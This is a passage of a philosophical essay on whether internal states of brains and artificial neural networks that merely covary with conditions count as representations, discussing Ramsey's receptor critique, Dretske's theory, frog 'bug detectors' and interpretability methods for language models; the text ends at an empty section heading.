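# Whether states that merely covary with conditions count as representations in neural networks

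## Detectors, content and the parts of a neural network

Neuroscientists and AI researchers often describe the internal states of brains and artificial neural networks as representations. A neuroscientist finds a cell that fires when a face appears and writes that it represents faces. An AI researcher finds a unit in a language model (a network trained to predict the next word of a text) that becomes active when the text mentions dogs, and writes that it represents dogs. In both cases, the evidence is that an internal state covaries with a condition outside it. Philosophers disagree about whether this shows that the state is a representation. William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a state which merely responds to something is not a representation, but only a link between a cause and its effect. Several philosophers have since replied, some by disputing his standard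 for representation and others by arguing that the states meet it.

Suppose a unit's activity rises on "puppy", "spaniel" and "the terrier barked", and stays near zero on recipes and tax advice. The disagreement is over how to describe this unit, and the recordings fit both descriptions. On the first, the model contains something that stands for dogs and uses it whenever dogs matter to the next word. On the second, certain words raise the unit's activity, the unit raises the activity of other units, and some words become more likely in the output. The second description doesn't require anything inside the model to be about dogs.

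### Units, layers and activations

A neural network consists of many simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (Hinton, 1992) describes how a unit computes its activity in two steps. The unit first multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on its connection and adds the products to get its total input, $x_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ij}$. It then applies a fixed function to this total to get its own activity, or activation. A common choice at the time was $y_j = 1/(1+e^{-x_j})$, which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. With incoming activities of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 2 and −4, the total is 0 and the unit's activity is 0.5.

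Designers arrange units in layers. The input layer receives the data, the output layer produces the result, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Hinton gives the example of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 256 input units for the patches of ink, nine hidden units, and ten output units, one for each digit.

Training sets the weights. The experimenter presents an image, compares the ten output activities with the desired ones, and changes every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. The back-propagation algorithm makes this practical by computing, for each weight, how fast the error would change if that weight changed. Nobody specifies what a hidden unit should respond to. Training determines this, so researchers have to find it out afterwards.

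A layer's activation vector is the list of its units' activities at one moment. For a layer of nine hidden units, the vector has nine numbers, which locate a point in a nine-dimensional activation space. Layers in current language models have thousands of units, and each layer computes a separate activation vector for every position in the text.

Researchers call a unit or a direction in activation space a feature when they link it to some property, such as being about dogs. A direction is a fixed weighting of many units, so a layer can contain a feature even if no single unit tracks the property. An early example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, it had no vowel unit and separated vowels from consonants by two patterns of activity across all its hidden units.

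A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activation vectors, such as whether a passage is about dogs. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector of the network under study from a few features in a very large learned set. Researchers do not need to choose a property in advance. They name each feature after training, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

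Researchers intervene on a network by changing an internal state and observing the effect on the output. They might set a unit that responds to dogs to zero, or add a direction associated with dogs to the activations for a passage about tax. They call this steering when the aim is to direct the output. Unlike a probe, which finds a link between a state and a condition, an intervention tests what the state causes.

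### Covariation

A probe detects covariation. A state covaries with a condition when the two are reliably linked, so that the state's occurrence changes the probability of the condition.

Suppose that 10% of passages mention dogs, and that the unit fires on 90% of those and on 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 passages, 100 mention dogs and 90 of these make the unit fire. Of the remaining 900, 45 make it fire as well. That is 135 firings in all, 90 of them on dog passages:

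$$P(\text{dogs} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.135} \approx 0.67$$

Firing therefore raises the probability that a passage mentions dogs from 10% to about 67%. The unit does not fire on 865 passages, only 10 of which mention dogs, so not firing lowers the probability to about 1.2%.

The 67% depends on the collection of texts as well as on the unit. If only 1% of passages mention dogs, the same unit with the same response rates raises the probability to about 15%. The correlation is also symmetric. A mention of dogs is about 6.7 times as likely when the unit fires as it is overall, and the unit is about 6.7 times as likely to fire when a passage mentions dogs (90%, against 13.5% overall). But a unit can represent dogs without dogs representing the unit.

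Covariation is usually understood as one thing raising the probability of another. Artiga (2012) contrasts this with a definition from the philosopher Jesse Prinz, under which dogs covary with a person's concept of a dog if, other things being equal, dogs would cause that concept to occur in all nearby possible worlds where the person has it. Prinz's definition therefore covers possible cases as well as the actual ones that the passage counts measure.

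On either reading, covariation is common. Smoke raises the probability of fire, and the number of rings in a stump covaries with the age of the tree. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, gives the example of a shattered window, which covaries with the rock that broke it. Philosophers following Paul Grice say that smoke "means" fire in a natural sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrast with the non-natural meaning that philosophers usually ascribe to thoughts and beliefs. Few people would say that a broken window contains a representation of a rock. If the dog unit is a representation, something other than the 67% must distinguish it from the window.

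### How "detector" entered neuroscience

Mollon (1977), in *Neural Analysis*, traces the habit of naming cells after what makes them fire to 1953. That year, the physiologist Horace Barlow described cells in the frog's retina that were especially sensitive to a small object moving within their receptive field, the area where a stimulus can affect the cell. Barlow remarked that they could serve the frog as "fly detectors".

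The better-known experiment came six years later, in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). Physiologists had mostly studied the retina by flashing small spots of light at it, and Lettvin and his colleagues suspected that this method was misleading. If the eye picks out patterns that matter to a frog, experimenters should show it a wide range of things, including things it would eat or flee from. They placed each frog facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, and used magnets to move objects over the inner surface. As the objects moved, they recorded from single optic nerve fibres and from the fibres' endings in the tectum, the frog's main visual centre.

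"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" sorted nearly all the fibres in the frog's optic nerve into four groups. Their responses changed little between bright and dim light. Contrast detectors responded to any sharp edge, moving or still, in a field about 2° wide. Moving-edge detectors, with fields of about 12°, responded only while an edge was moving, and dimming detectors, with fields of about 15°, responded to a loss of light. The fourth group, the convexity detectors, became famous.

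A convexity detector responded when a small dark object, 3° across or less, passed through its field. It did not respond to a long straight edge. When the experimenters moved a dark square 8° wide through a 7° field side first, the fibre did not fire, but it responded well when the square moved corner first. Jerky motion produced a better response than smooth motion. If the object came in and stopped, the fibre went on firing for a long time, until a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect.

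One test used a colour photograph of grass and flowers taken from a frog's point of view. Lettvin and colleagues waved the photograph in front of the eye and got no response. When they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the fibre stopped responding.

Such a fibre is clearly more selective than a light meter, and Lettvin and colleagues admitted that they were tempted to call the group "bug perceivers". Their stated rule for naming was that a fibre measures how much of a certain quality a stimulus contains, and that the quality is whatever excites the fibre most. By that rule, "bug" goes beyond the evidence, because the effective stimuli they describe are discs, corners, dots and a fly-sized object on a magnet. Morgan also notes that the cells respond best to small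 dark moving dots, even though the name "bug detector" stuck. The frog's behaviour doesn't help to choose between the names, since a frog leaps at any object of the right size that moves like an insect, and starves among insects that lie still.

Barlow had doubts about the vocabulary as well. He and two colleagues published a study of the rabbit's retina in 1964 in which, as Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) records, they largely agreed with Lettvin's ideas but did "not feel happy with the names they give their units". In Barlow (1969), *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, the term is "trigger feature", meaning the pattern that sets the cell off. (This is a different use of the word from "trigger" for an internal state that sets off one particular output.)

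Barlow also suggested that a cell's firing rate might signal how certain it is that the trigger feature is present. He worked the idea out for an idealised cell that responds to increases in light. The cell's signal grows as the probability of receiving that amount of light under unchanged lighting shrinks. Recordings from cells in the cat's retina partly resembled the calculated curves, although the real cells levelled off at roughly 100 impulses per second. The proposal makes covariation a matter of degree, but a firing rate that rises with the strength of the evidence is still an instance of covariation.

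David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's brain that responded to lines and edges. Spots of light had little effect on many of them. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the breakthrough came by chance in 1958, when they slid a black dot into their apparatus and a cell "went off like a machine gun". *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) reported detailed studies of 45 cells from 24 cats. A vertical slit of light drove one cell strongly, while a horizontal slit in the same place had no effect. Another cell responded only when a border between light and dark was in an exact position. Hubel and Wiesel explained this selectivity by the layout of the receptive field, in which light on some regions excites the cell and light on neighbouring regions inhibits it. Such cells became known as edge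 detectors, and by 1977 Mollon called the catalogue of feature detectors "a very long one".

### Hidden units as detectors

In the 1980s the connectionists, who used artificial neural networks to model the mind, described their hidden units in much the same terms. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) wrote that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". One of their networks learned two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to activate the output units for the right person or people. They trained it on 100 of the 104 such facts in the two trees.

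The network had 24 input units, one for each person, so nothing in the input marked nationality, generation or branch of the family. These units fed into six hidden units. After 1,500 passes through the training facts, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another distinguished the generations, and a third distinguished the branches of the family.

Rumelhart and colleagues inferred these roles from the weights between the input units for people and each hidden unit, and called the result "receptive fields", a term from physiology. The term fits because each person activates just one of those input units, so the weight from that unit shows how the person affects the hidden unit, much as a recording from a neuron shows how a stimulus affects it.

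They also wrote that a learning procedure has to determine when each hidden unit should be active, and that this "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". In a later article for general readers, Hinton wrote that a hidden unit "can choose what it represents" by changes to its weights. Both remarks treat the conditions under which a unit is active as what it represents, which is the step Ramsey rejects.

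The family-tree network provides evidence beyond covariation. It correctly completed the four facts that the experimenters had held back from training, and they credited this to hidden features that capture the structure of the families. Four cases are not many, but this explanation is a claim about how the network uses its hidden units, and response profiles alone could not support it.

### Vehicle, content and error

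A representation has a vehicle and a content, which are easy to confuse. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing. Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes it as a physical state or structure with causal powers that is responsible for producing behaviour. The content is what the representation is about, and it determines when the representation is accurate or mistaken. For the dog unit, the vehicle is an activity level, say 0.8, at a particular place in the network. The content, if there is one, might be that the passage concerns a dog.

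Knowing every detail of the vehicle isn't enough to identify its content. The dog unit's activity covaries with dogs, but also with the word "dog" and related words, with pets in general, and with passages in which "bark" is likely to appear soon. Similarly, the frog's fibre covaries with both bugs and small dark moving things, because in a pond small dark moving things are often bugs. In the laboratory, the fibre also responds to a black disc drifting across the hemisphere. That response is a misrepresentation if the content is "bug" but correct if the content is "small dark moving thing", and the electrical record is the same in both cases.

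The difference between covariation and aboutness is clearest in cases of error. Of the dog unit's 135 firings, 45 occurred on passages without dogs. Those 45 are mistakes if the unit represents dogs as present, but not if it only covaries with dogs. In that case, they only explain why the probability that a passage contains dogs when the unit fires is 67% rather than 100%. Similarly, a tree sometimes grows two rings in a year of interrupted growth, which may mislead a forester who counts the rings but doesn't make the tree wrong about its age.

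One could try to get content out of covariation by tightening the link. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* attributes to the philosopher Fred Dretske, in work from 1981, the proposal that a state represents a property if and only if the probability of the property, given the state, equals 1. The dog unit would then not represent anything to do with dogs. A state that met the condition could never be mistaken, since it would never occur without the thing it represents. Loosening the link so that the unit represents whatever makes it fire also rules out mistakes. If a passage about wolves makes the unit fire, then its content was "dogs or wolves" all along, and it has not misrepresented the passage.

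To allow for error, a theory of representation has to distinguish the conditions a state is supposed to covary with from the others it covaries with. Counting how often the state fires in each condition can't establish this distinction. Dretske later tried to base it on the function that a state acquires through evolution or learning.

If such a theory succeeded in assigning the content "dog" to the unit, it would answer a question about how a representation relates to what it represents. Morgan points out that what makes something a representation in the first place is a separate question. Ramsey's challenge is to answer this second question by saying what the unit does inside the model that makes it reasonable to call it a representation of anything.

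## What a state must do to count as a representation

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book, Ramsey (2007) asks cognitive scientists to say what it is for something to function as a representation in a physical system, without assuming that some part of the system understands what the representation means. He calls this the job description challenge. Geneticists had a similar description of what genes do before they knew which molecules did it, and they used the description to look for the molecules.

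Everyday examples of representation are of limited help here. Beliefs and memories are about things, but being about dogs isn't a physical process like pumping ions, so a scientist who opens up a brain doesn't know what to look for. Maps, road signs and thermometers have the clearer job of informing somebody. Driftwood on an empty beach may trace the route to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. A theory of the mind can't appeal to such a user, because a little person in the head who read the brain's maps would also need a mind, and therefore more maps.

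Ramsey makes three demands on any state that a theory calls a representation, though he offers no definition. The state must have content. It must be capable of error, because researchers posit representations partly to explain why people and animals get things wrong. And its content must be relevant to what it does in the system. Ramsey takes this last demand from Dretske and deliberately leaves "relevant" vague for now.

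Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, divides the demands a little differently. In his version, a mental representation must have content of its own, not borrowed from an interpreter; it must interact causally with other states; and its content must be linked to those interactions. He thinks Ramsey's argument depends mostly on the third demand. If a state's content is "just along for the ride", one could describe the state equally well as a causal relay, which passes an effect from cause to outcome without standing for anything.

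Ramsey illustrates the challenge with a pump. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure in an organism is a pump, but when asked how it pumps, she says only that it absorbs a certain chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so her theory describes something more like a sponge, even if she calls it a pump. Ramsey thinks much of neuroscience is in this position. If a researcher explains how a cell represents edges by saying that it fires when there is an edge, she has described a cell that responds to edges, but she still has to explain why that response counts as representing them.

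### Two questions about a compass

A compass needle indicates magnetic north because its position depends, by physical law, on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. This explains why the needle's position means north and not something else, but not why a compass is a representational device. It is one because people read the needle to find out which way they are facing. Ramsey points out that someone could understand the magnetism perfectly and have no idea how a compass functions as a representation. Conversely, a hiker may know what a compass is for without knowing why it points north.

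The dog unit's firing record is like the needle's dependence on the field. It may help to explain why the unit's content is "dogs", if the unit has a content. But nothing in the record corresponds to the hiker. (Ramsey admits that the compass is a poor model of the mind in this respect, since its user is a thinking person, and the whole difficulty is to find something inside a system that does the user's part without being one.)

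Ramsey insists on separating the question of how a state gets its content from the question of how it serves as a representation. He does so because philosophers had spent decades trying to derive content from physical laws, causal history, evolutionary function or a state's relations to other states, and some wrote as if a theory of content would be a complete theory of representation. He thinks working scientists should worry more about the second question. A psychologist can posit a state that serves as a representation in her model and leave philosophers to explain how it got its content. But if she can't say how the state serves as a representation, there is no reason to call her theory representational.

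Hutto (2011), in *Representation reconsidered*, describes the challenge as including two tasks, explaining what determines a state's content and explaining how the state functions. Ramsey defines it more narrowly in his chapter, where he says that meeting the challenge is not the same as explaining content, although a complete theory would need to do both.

Sprevak thinks that Ramsey's book conflates what makes a state work as a representation with what gives it its content. Ramsey argues that an internal model works as a representation because the system reasons with it in place of the thing modelled, and also that the model gets its content from sharing a structure with that thing. Sprevak accepts that people may reason with models that share the structure of their targets. But he says it doesn't follow that the shared structure gives the models their content, which could come from their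 causes or their history.

Ramsey (2016) later moved in this direction in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, arguing that some theories philosophers treat as rivals are better seen as complementary, because one explains content and another explains function. He applies the idea to cognitive maps in the hippocampus, a part of the brain where some cells fire when an animal is in a particular place. On such a view, covariation with a place could fix what a cell stands for, while the cell's part in a map that the animal navigates by could explain why it stands for anything. So under Ramsey's standard, covariation can contribute to representation but is not enough for it.

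### Two ways to fail

Ramsey complains that the philosopher Ruth Millikan's answer to the challenge leaves the consumer of a representation unexplained. On one reading of her theory, a state functions as a representation when some consumer treats it as indicating a condition. This makes sense of a bird that responds to another bird's alarm call, but it is less clear what it means for one part of a brain to treat another part's activity as a sign. If the first part has to understand the sign, the theory assumes the ability it was supposed to explain. Ramsey says that Millikan leaves representation "under-reduced", though he concedes in a footnote that her theory can be read in a way that would meet the challenge.

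On Dretske's account, roughly, a state becomes a representation when it indicates some condition and learning gives it control over behaviour because it indicates that condition. This account is fully mechanical and doesn't depend on an inner reader. Ramsey objects that the same kind of description fits things that nobody regards as representations, such as the firing pin of a gun, so Dretske has "over-reduced" representation to something ordinary and widespread.

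Ramsey raises the worry that no theory of representation could satisfy him. If someone explains representation in purely causal terms, he can say that they have explained it away, and if they don't, he can say that they have left it mysterious. He replies that classical computational theories, which model thinking as a program operating on symbols, avoid both problems.

He also narrows the question to whether some part of a system functions in a way that people would recognise as representing, and how it does so. One can always describe a thing in representational terms, even by saying that a rock believes it should sit still. Such a description is never strictly necessary, because physics could in principle describe every system without mentioning representations. He accepts that answering his question involves a judgement call.

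Over-reduction is the weaker of Ramsey's two complaints. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, points out that successful reductions often seem to lose the thing they explain. When biochemists explained life by the behaviour of carbon-based molecules, the supposed vital force disappeared from the account. If scientists ever explain representation fully, she argues, the word "representation" will drop out at some level, and what remains may look like mere causal relays. This seems right, so it can't count against Dretske that his conditions, taken one at a time, don't mention representation. But an account of a heart in terms of valves and chambers also leaves out the word "pump", and anyone who follows it can see why a heart is a pump. Ramsey's complaint has to be that nobody who followed Dretske's account would see why the state is a representation, and he needs examples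 to show that.

### Four notions and their verdicts

Ramsey sorts representations by what researchers cite as making them representations. Grush (2008), in *Representation Reconsidered*, and Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, both summarise the results:

- **Input-output representations** are symbols that one component of a computing system passes to another. Ramsey accepts them, although Tonneau notes that he later expresses doubts.
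- **Structural representations** are parts of an internal model that a system uses in place of the thing modelled, as with a map. Ramsey accepts them without reservation.
- **Receptors** are states that respond reliably to a condition, or in other words detectors. Ramsey rejects them.
- **Tacit representations** are the know-how that researchers ascribe to a system because it responds to its inputs in suitable ways. Ramsey rejects these too, since on the same grounds a photocopier would know how to collate paper.

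An example from arithmetic shows why he accepts the input-output kind. To multiply 23 by 57, a machine might work out 23 × 50 = 1150 and 23 × 7 = 161, then pass both results to a component that adds them to get 1311. We can't understand this component as an adder unless we take its inputs to stand for numbers, so what they stand for is part of the explanation of how the machine multiplies.

The two notions that Ramsey accepts come from classical computational theories, and he finds the other two mainly in neuroscience and connectionism. He suspects that the newer theories have largely stopped being representational without their proponents noticing. Grush objects that the kinds of representation don't match the kinds of theory. For example, some researchers model the brain with tools from control engineering, and their models are nothing like classical programs but contain internal models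 of the sort that Ramsey accepts. So even someone who agreed with all four verdicts couldn't conclude that a language model has no representations just because it is a neural network, and would have to find out what its states do.

### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Ramsey argues that what counts as a representation is more than a question of terminology. The psychologist Herbert Roitblat had treated it as one in 1982, when he defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes and called it "innocuous" to assume that representations exist. Ramsey responds by imagining a scientist who announces that representations cause most illnesses, but who uses "representation" to mean viruses and bacteria. She can truthfully say that her representations explain a great deal, but they cause illness by infecting people, which doesn't involve standing for anything. Ramsey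 adds that he made a related mistake in 1997, when he asked only whether representations did explanatory work and not whether they did it as representations.

Ramsey compares two people who are confused about dogs. One thinks that the word "dog" refers to cats, a mistake she can correct with a dictionary. The other thinks that dogs are a kind of cat, and so expects them to be like cats. Ramsey believes that cognitive scientists are in the second person's position. Once they call a state a representation, they feel entitled to say that it can be false and that this explains a mistake in behaviour, but they aren't entitled to say so if the state is only a relay.

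His best reason, I would have thought, for anyone who cares about the science, is a thought experiment about the alternative.

If responding to an input is enough to represent it, the representational theory of mind has no conceivable rival. Any theory of a mental ability needs internal states that respond to particular inputs, so even a theory meant to do without representations would count as representational. The claim that the mind uses representations would then be true by definition, rather than the empirical discovery about brains it was supposed to be.

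Ramsey's book opens by comparing representation to the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's system the stars circled the Earth every day, and a solid sphere explained how they kept their positions relative to one another. Copernicus had the Earth turn instead, so the stars could stand still in empty space with nothing holding them in place. Yet he kept the spheres, Kepler kept them in a semi-abstract form, and astronomers gave them up only after Descartes had reconceived space as a giant container. Ramsey thinks that representation has likewise outlived the theories in which it helped explain anything. He says the comparison is imperfect in two ways. Astronomers knew what the spheres were for, while cognitive scientists have never agreed on what representations are for, and "representation" covers several notions where "sphere" covered one. The history shows that scientists can keep an idea that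 no longer explains anything, but whether they have done so with representation depends on Ramsey's verdict on detectors.

### Whether ordinary intuition should decide

Ramsey asks whether each candidate plays a recognisably representational role. He prefers this test to a definition because definitions tend to admit absurd cases. Allen Newell proposed in 1980 that X designates Y for some process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. Ramsey replies that when his digestive system takes in a cold beer, its behaviour depends on what he had for lunch, but the beer doesn't designate his lunch. He suspects that the everyday concept of representation, like the concept of a game, has many overlapping features and no neat definition.

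Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, thinks Ramsey gives intuition too much authority. A scientist may stipulate a relation, call it "information" or "content", and see whether it helps to explain the data. Dretske did this when he defined information by conditional probabilities, so Rupert rejects the objection that a detector doesn't literally tell anyone anything. He suspects that Ramsey assumes a description theory of reference, on which a term applies only to things that fit a description fixed in advance. But scientific terms have often survived large changes in what scientists believed about the things they named.

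Rupert agrees with Ramsey that scientists can't call just anything a representation, and that the scientific use of the term needs some principled connection with the ordinary one. Ramsey allows technical notions that depart from everyday ones as long as they overlap enough. The two philosophers disagree about how much overlap is enough, and neither has a rule for measuring it.

Relying on ordinary usage may also exclude the cases Ramsey wants to keep. Tonneau argues that people can use one thing to represent another only if they know something about the other thing independently. Someone who reads a thermometer, for example, already knows about heat and cold. On his view, an animal whose only access to its surroundings is through its internal states can't use those states to represent the surroundings, however closely they match. A key opens a lock because the two match, but nobody says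 that the key represents the lock. Tonneau concludes that there are no representations in the brain. Ramsey can resist this conclusion only by loosening the everyday idea of a user, and if he does that for maps, he needs a reason not to do the same for detectors.

*Representation Re-construed* draws on scientific practice to defend the receptor notion, with the added condition that scientists ascribe such representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This explains why they don't accept the absurd cases. It would also mean that a language model's detectors count as representations only if researchers think of the model as something like an organism, which seems a strange thing for the answer to depend on.

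Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, would drop the search for a special property. Someone who found a computer on a beach and wanted to work out how it functions would benefit from thinking of its electrical states as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates, because they could then use a logical model to describe what causes what. Richmond argues that representational language helps neuroscientists in the same way, whether or not the states "really" represent. He may well be right about why the language is useful, but a researcher can't learn from its usefulness whether the dog unit does anything that a relay couldn't do.

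### How content could be relevant

Rupert uses an example from Dretske's work to show the difficulty with Ramsey's demand for relevance. When an opera singer shatters a glass, the words she is singing have a meaning, but the glass would have broken just the same if they had meant something else. Similarly, a neural state affects its neighbours through its physical properties, while what it is about may be far away or long past. If relevance required content itself to affect neurons, no state would count as a representation, not even the structural ones that Ramsey accepts.

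Dretske's solution is to distinguish what triggers an event from what explains why the trigger has that effect. Suppose a state in a farmer's brain becomes active when she sees a cow, and occasionally when she mistakes a horse for one. While she was learning, fetching the milking stool was useful when the state was active and a cow was there. That success strengthened the connection between the state and fetching the stool. The state's physical properties now trigger the movement, but they lead her to fetch a stool rather than a saddle because of the state's past link with cows. Dretske calls this past link a structuring cause, and says that the same learning process gives the state the content "cow". Activity in front of a horse is then an error, so the account also meets the requirement that a representation can be mistaken.

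Training might play this part in a neural network. It set the dog unit's outgoing weights based on what tended to follow in the text when the unit was active. Ramsey would reply that the correlation alone explains the weights, and that calling it content adds nothing. Shea argues instead that content helps explain how a system succeeds at its tasks.

Egan rejects the demand, which she says "puts the cart before the horse". On her view, scientists first work out what a state does and then assign it a content that highlights the part of the process that interests them. Saying that the frog's cell represents a fly draws attention to what usually triggers it in a pond, while saying that it represents frog food draws attention to the nutrition that follows. Content looks relevant to the state's causal role because scientists chose it to describe that role. The vehicle is real and has effects,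 but its content belongs to what she calls a gloss on the theory.

Egan's account avoids the puzzle about how content could cause anything. For Egan, a state is a representation rather than a mere relay if a theorist has given it a content as part of explaining some ability. The drawback is that two networks with identical weights could then differ in whether they contain representations, if only one of them had been explained this way. Ramsey (2021) argues in *Defending Representation Realism* that deflationary accounts of this general kind either misdescribe scientific practice or turn into one of the positions they were meant to replace, realism or eliminativism about representations.

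### Rupert's answer to "as a representation"

Rupert agrees that content must help explain something, and argues that detectors can meet this requirement. He first objects to one version of Ramsey's argument, on which covariation seems too common outside minds to explain anything distinctive about them. Rupert replies that a science can have its own distinctive kinds of things even when they are built from common ingredients. Electrostatic forces, for example, are everywhere and play a part in how cells copy DNA into RNA, but nobody concludes that molecular biologists should stop talking about nucleic acids.

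Rupert recognises that this doesn't settle the matter, because Ramsey's deeper worry is that detectors do the same job in a brain as in a thermostat. He replies that a detector becomes a mental representation when it meets three further conditions. It must work within a larger system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour. It must contribute to that behaviour partly through its representation-like abilities, for example by helping to direct actions at the thing it tracks. And it must have acquired its role through processes distinctive of cognition; back-propagation is one of his examples.

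Rupert imagines a unit whose activity covaries with the presence of an acquaintance, John. The unit helps produce the greeting "Hi, John", and on another day it helps the person hand John something he had asked to borrow. It also helps explain why the person once says "Hi, John" to a stranger, Tom. Giving the unit the content "John or Tom" would avoid calling this a mistake, but Rupert compares that to overfitting in statistics, because it accommodates one odd observation and would probably make worse predictions about new ones.

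Strictly speaking, Rupert's account answers a different question from Ramsey's. It says what makes something a mental representation, and takes no position on whether detectors outside minds represent anything or whether representation in general exists. Ramsey could also object that two of Rupert's conditions concern the detector's surroundings and history, which don't change what kind of thing it is. For example, a sponge placed inside a heart is still a sponge. In a language model, those two conditions would barely distinguish one hidden unit from another, because every hidden unit belongs to the same large system and back-propagation has shaped them all.

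The remaining condition is that the unit must help direct behaviour at the thing it tracks. The dog unit would need to help the model write appropriately about dogs, which researchers can test by intervening on the unit. But a unit that only made the word "leash" more likely would also contribute to text about dogs. Rupert's own examples involve more than this, because the John unit contributes to several different actions, each of which makes sense as a response to John.

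## The argument that detectors are only causal relays

On what Ramsey calls the receptor notion of representation, an internal state represents a condition if the condition regularly and reliably causes the state. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, describes this as a popular way of thinking in cognitive neuroscience, connectionist modelling and the study of animal minds, and argues that it is not a useful one. His argument goes roughly like this:

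1. Theories in these fields explain mental abilities by internal states that respond reliably to particular conditions.
2. Responding reliably to a condition is not a representational job.
3. A state doesn't acquire a representational job when evolution, learning or a designer gives it a role because it responds reliably.
4. So the states in these theories are not representations.

Ramsey supports premise 2 with examples. Iron rusts where there is water and oxygen, a climber's blood changes with altitude, and antibodies respond to particular invaders. A scientist can explain each response without supposing that it stands for what it responds to. Ramsey also suggests why neurons seem different. People use reliable responders to find things out. In a passage that Tonneau quotes, Ramsey says that the rising mercury in a thermometer "literally informs us" that the temperature is rising. He suspects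 that researchers have carried this idea over to brain cells, even though nobody reads them.

Morgan gives some reason to doubt premise 1. In 1988, Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to extract the shape of an object from its shading. Some of its units responded much like the edge and line detectors of the visual cortex, but an analysis of their role in the network suggested that they extracted information about curvature. Anyone who had only recorded the units' responses would have misunderstood how the network worked. Ramsey could fairly reply that a curvature detector is still a detector. But the example shows that a state can respond reliably to edges without that fact explaining anything the system does. Ramsey also accepts that a few connectionist theories posit internal models, so premise 1 is a claim about most of these theories, not all.

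Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Few people who call detectors representations think that a reliable response is enough. They usually also require the detector to have a function. Fred Dretske worked out this idea most fully in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and his theory is Ramsey's main target.

### Dretske's theory

Dretske starts with indication. An internal state C indicates a condition F if F is certain to hold, given C and some fixed background conditions B:

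$$P(F \mid C, B) = 1$$

Dretske's 1981 proposal left no room for error because it required the probability of a condition F, given a state C that represents it, to be 1. His later account requires this only for indication. C represents F once it has the function of indicating F, and it acquires that function when it comes to cause some movement M because it indicates F.

A rat in a box can get food by pressing a bar, but only while a lamp is on. From the start, the rat has a perceptual state C that occurs when the lamp is on, but C has no connection with pressing. The rat presses the bar now and then, and because only the presses it makes while C is active bring food, these rewards build a link from C to pressing. After training, C makes the rat press, and it does so because it indicated that the lamp was on. If C had indicated a draught instead, the same rewards would not have connected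 it to pressing.

Dretske makes content relevant to behaviour by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes, as in the case of the farmer and her cow. Activity in some of the rat's neurons triggers the press, while the link between those neurons and the lamp during training is the structuring cause. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* draws the same distinction for a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and the program are the structuring causes.

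Error becomes possible once training has given C its function. Suppose somebody shines a torch into the box while the lamp is off. C occurs, the rat presses, and no food comes. The background conditions have changed, so C no longer indicates that the lamp is on. But its function is still to indicate that, so it misrepresents the lamp as being on. This approach treats error as a kind of malfunction, and *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes it as the most popular strategy for dealing with the problem.

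Back-propagation does something similar to a hidden unit. If E is the network's error and ε is a small step size, the change to the weight from unit i to unit j is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\varepsilon \, y_i \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}$$

where $y_i$ is the activity of unit i and $x_j$ is the total input to unit j. Suppose that the dog unit's activity is 0.8, that raising the total input to unit j would reduce the error at a rate of 0.5, and that ε is 0.1. The weight then rises by 0.04. If the dog unit is silent, the weight doesn't change. So the unit's outgoing weights come to depend on what would have reduced the error on the passages where it was active, which is close to what Dretske means by recruitment. One difference is that the rat's state indicated the lamp before it had any effect on pressing. Training changes a hidden unit's incoming weights along with its outgoing ones, so what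 the unit responds to and what it does develop together.

Strictly speaking, the dog unit would indicate dogs only if the background conditions excluded every passage that makes it fire without a dog. Ramsey and his critics mostly discuss a looser kind of indication, in which C depends on F reliably but not perfectly.

This loosening matters because a state can be useful without being reliable. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes nocturnal crickets whose ears are sensitive to the ultrasound that hunting bats emit. Suppose that fleeing uses 1 unit of a cricket's energy, that getting caught is as bad as losing 100, and that fleeing always saves the cricket. Fleeing is then better on average whenever the chance of a bat is above 1%. Evolution could connect an ultrasound cell to the flight muscles even if 19 out of 20 alarms were false, and the cell would never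 have indicated bats in Dretske's sense. Dretske could say that the cell indicates ultrasound, but fleeing is useful because of the bats. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails to produce representation, although he thought parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

### Firing pins, taps and trees

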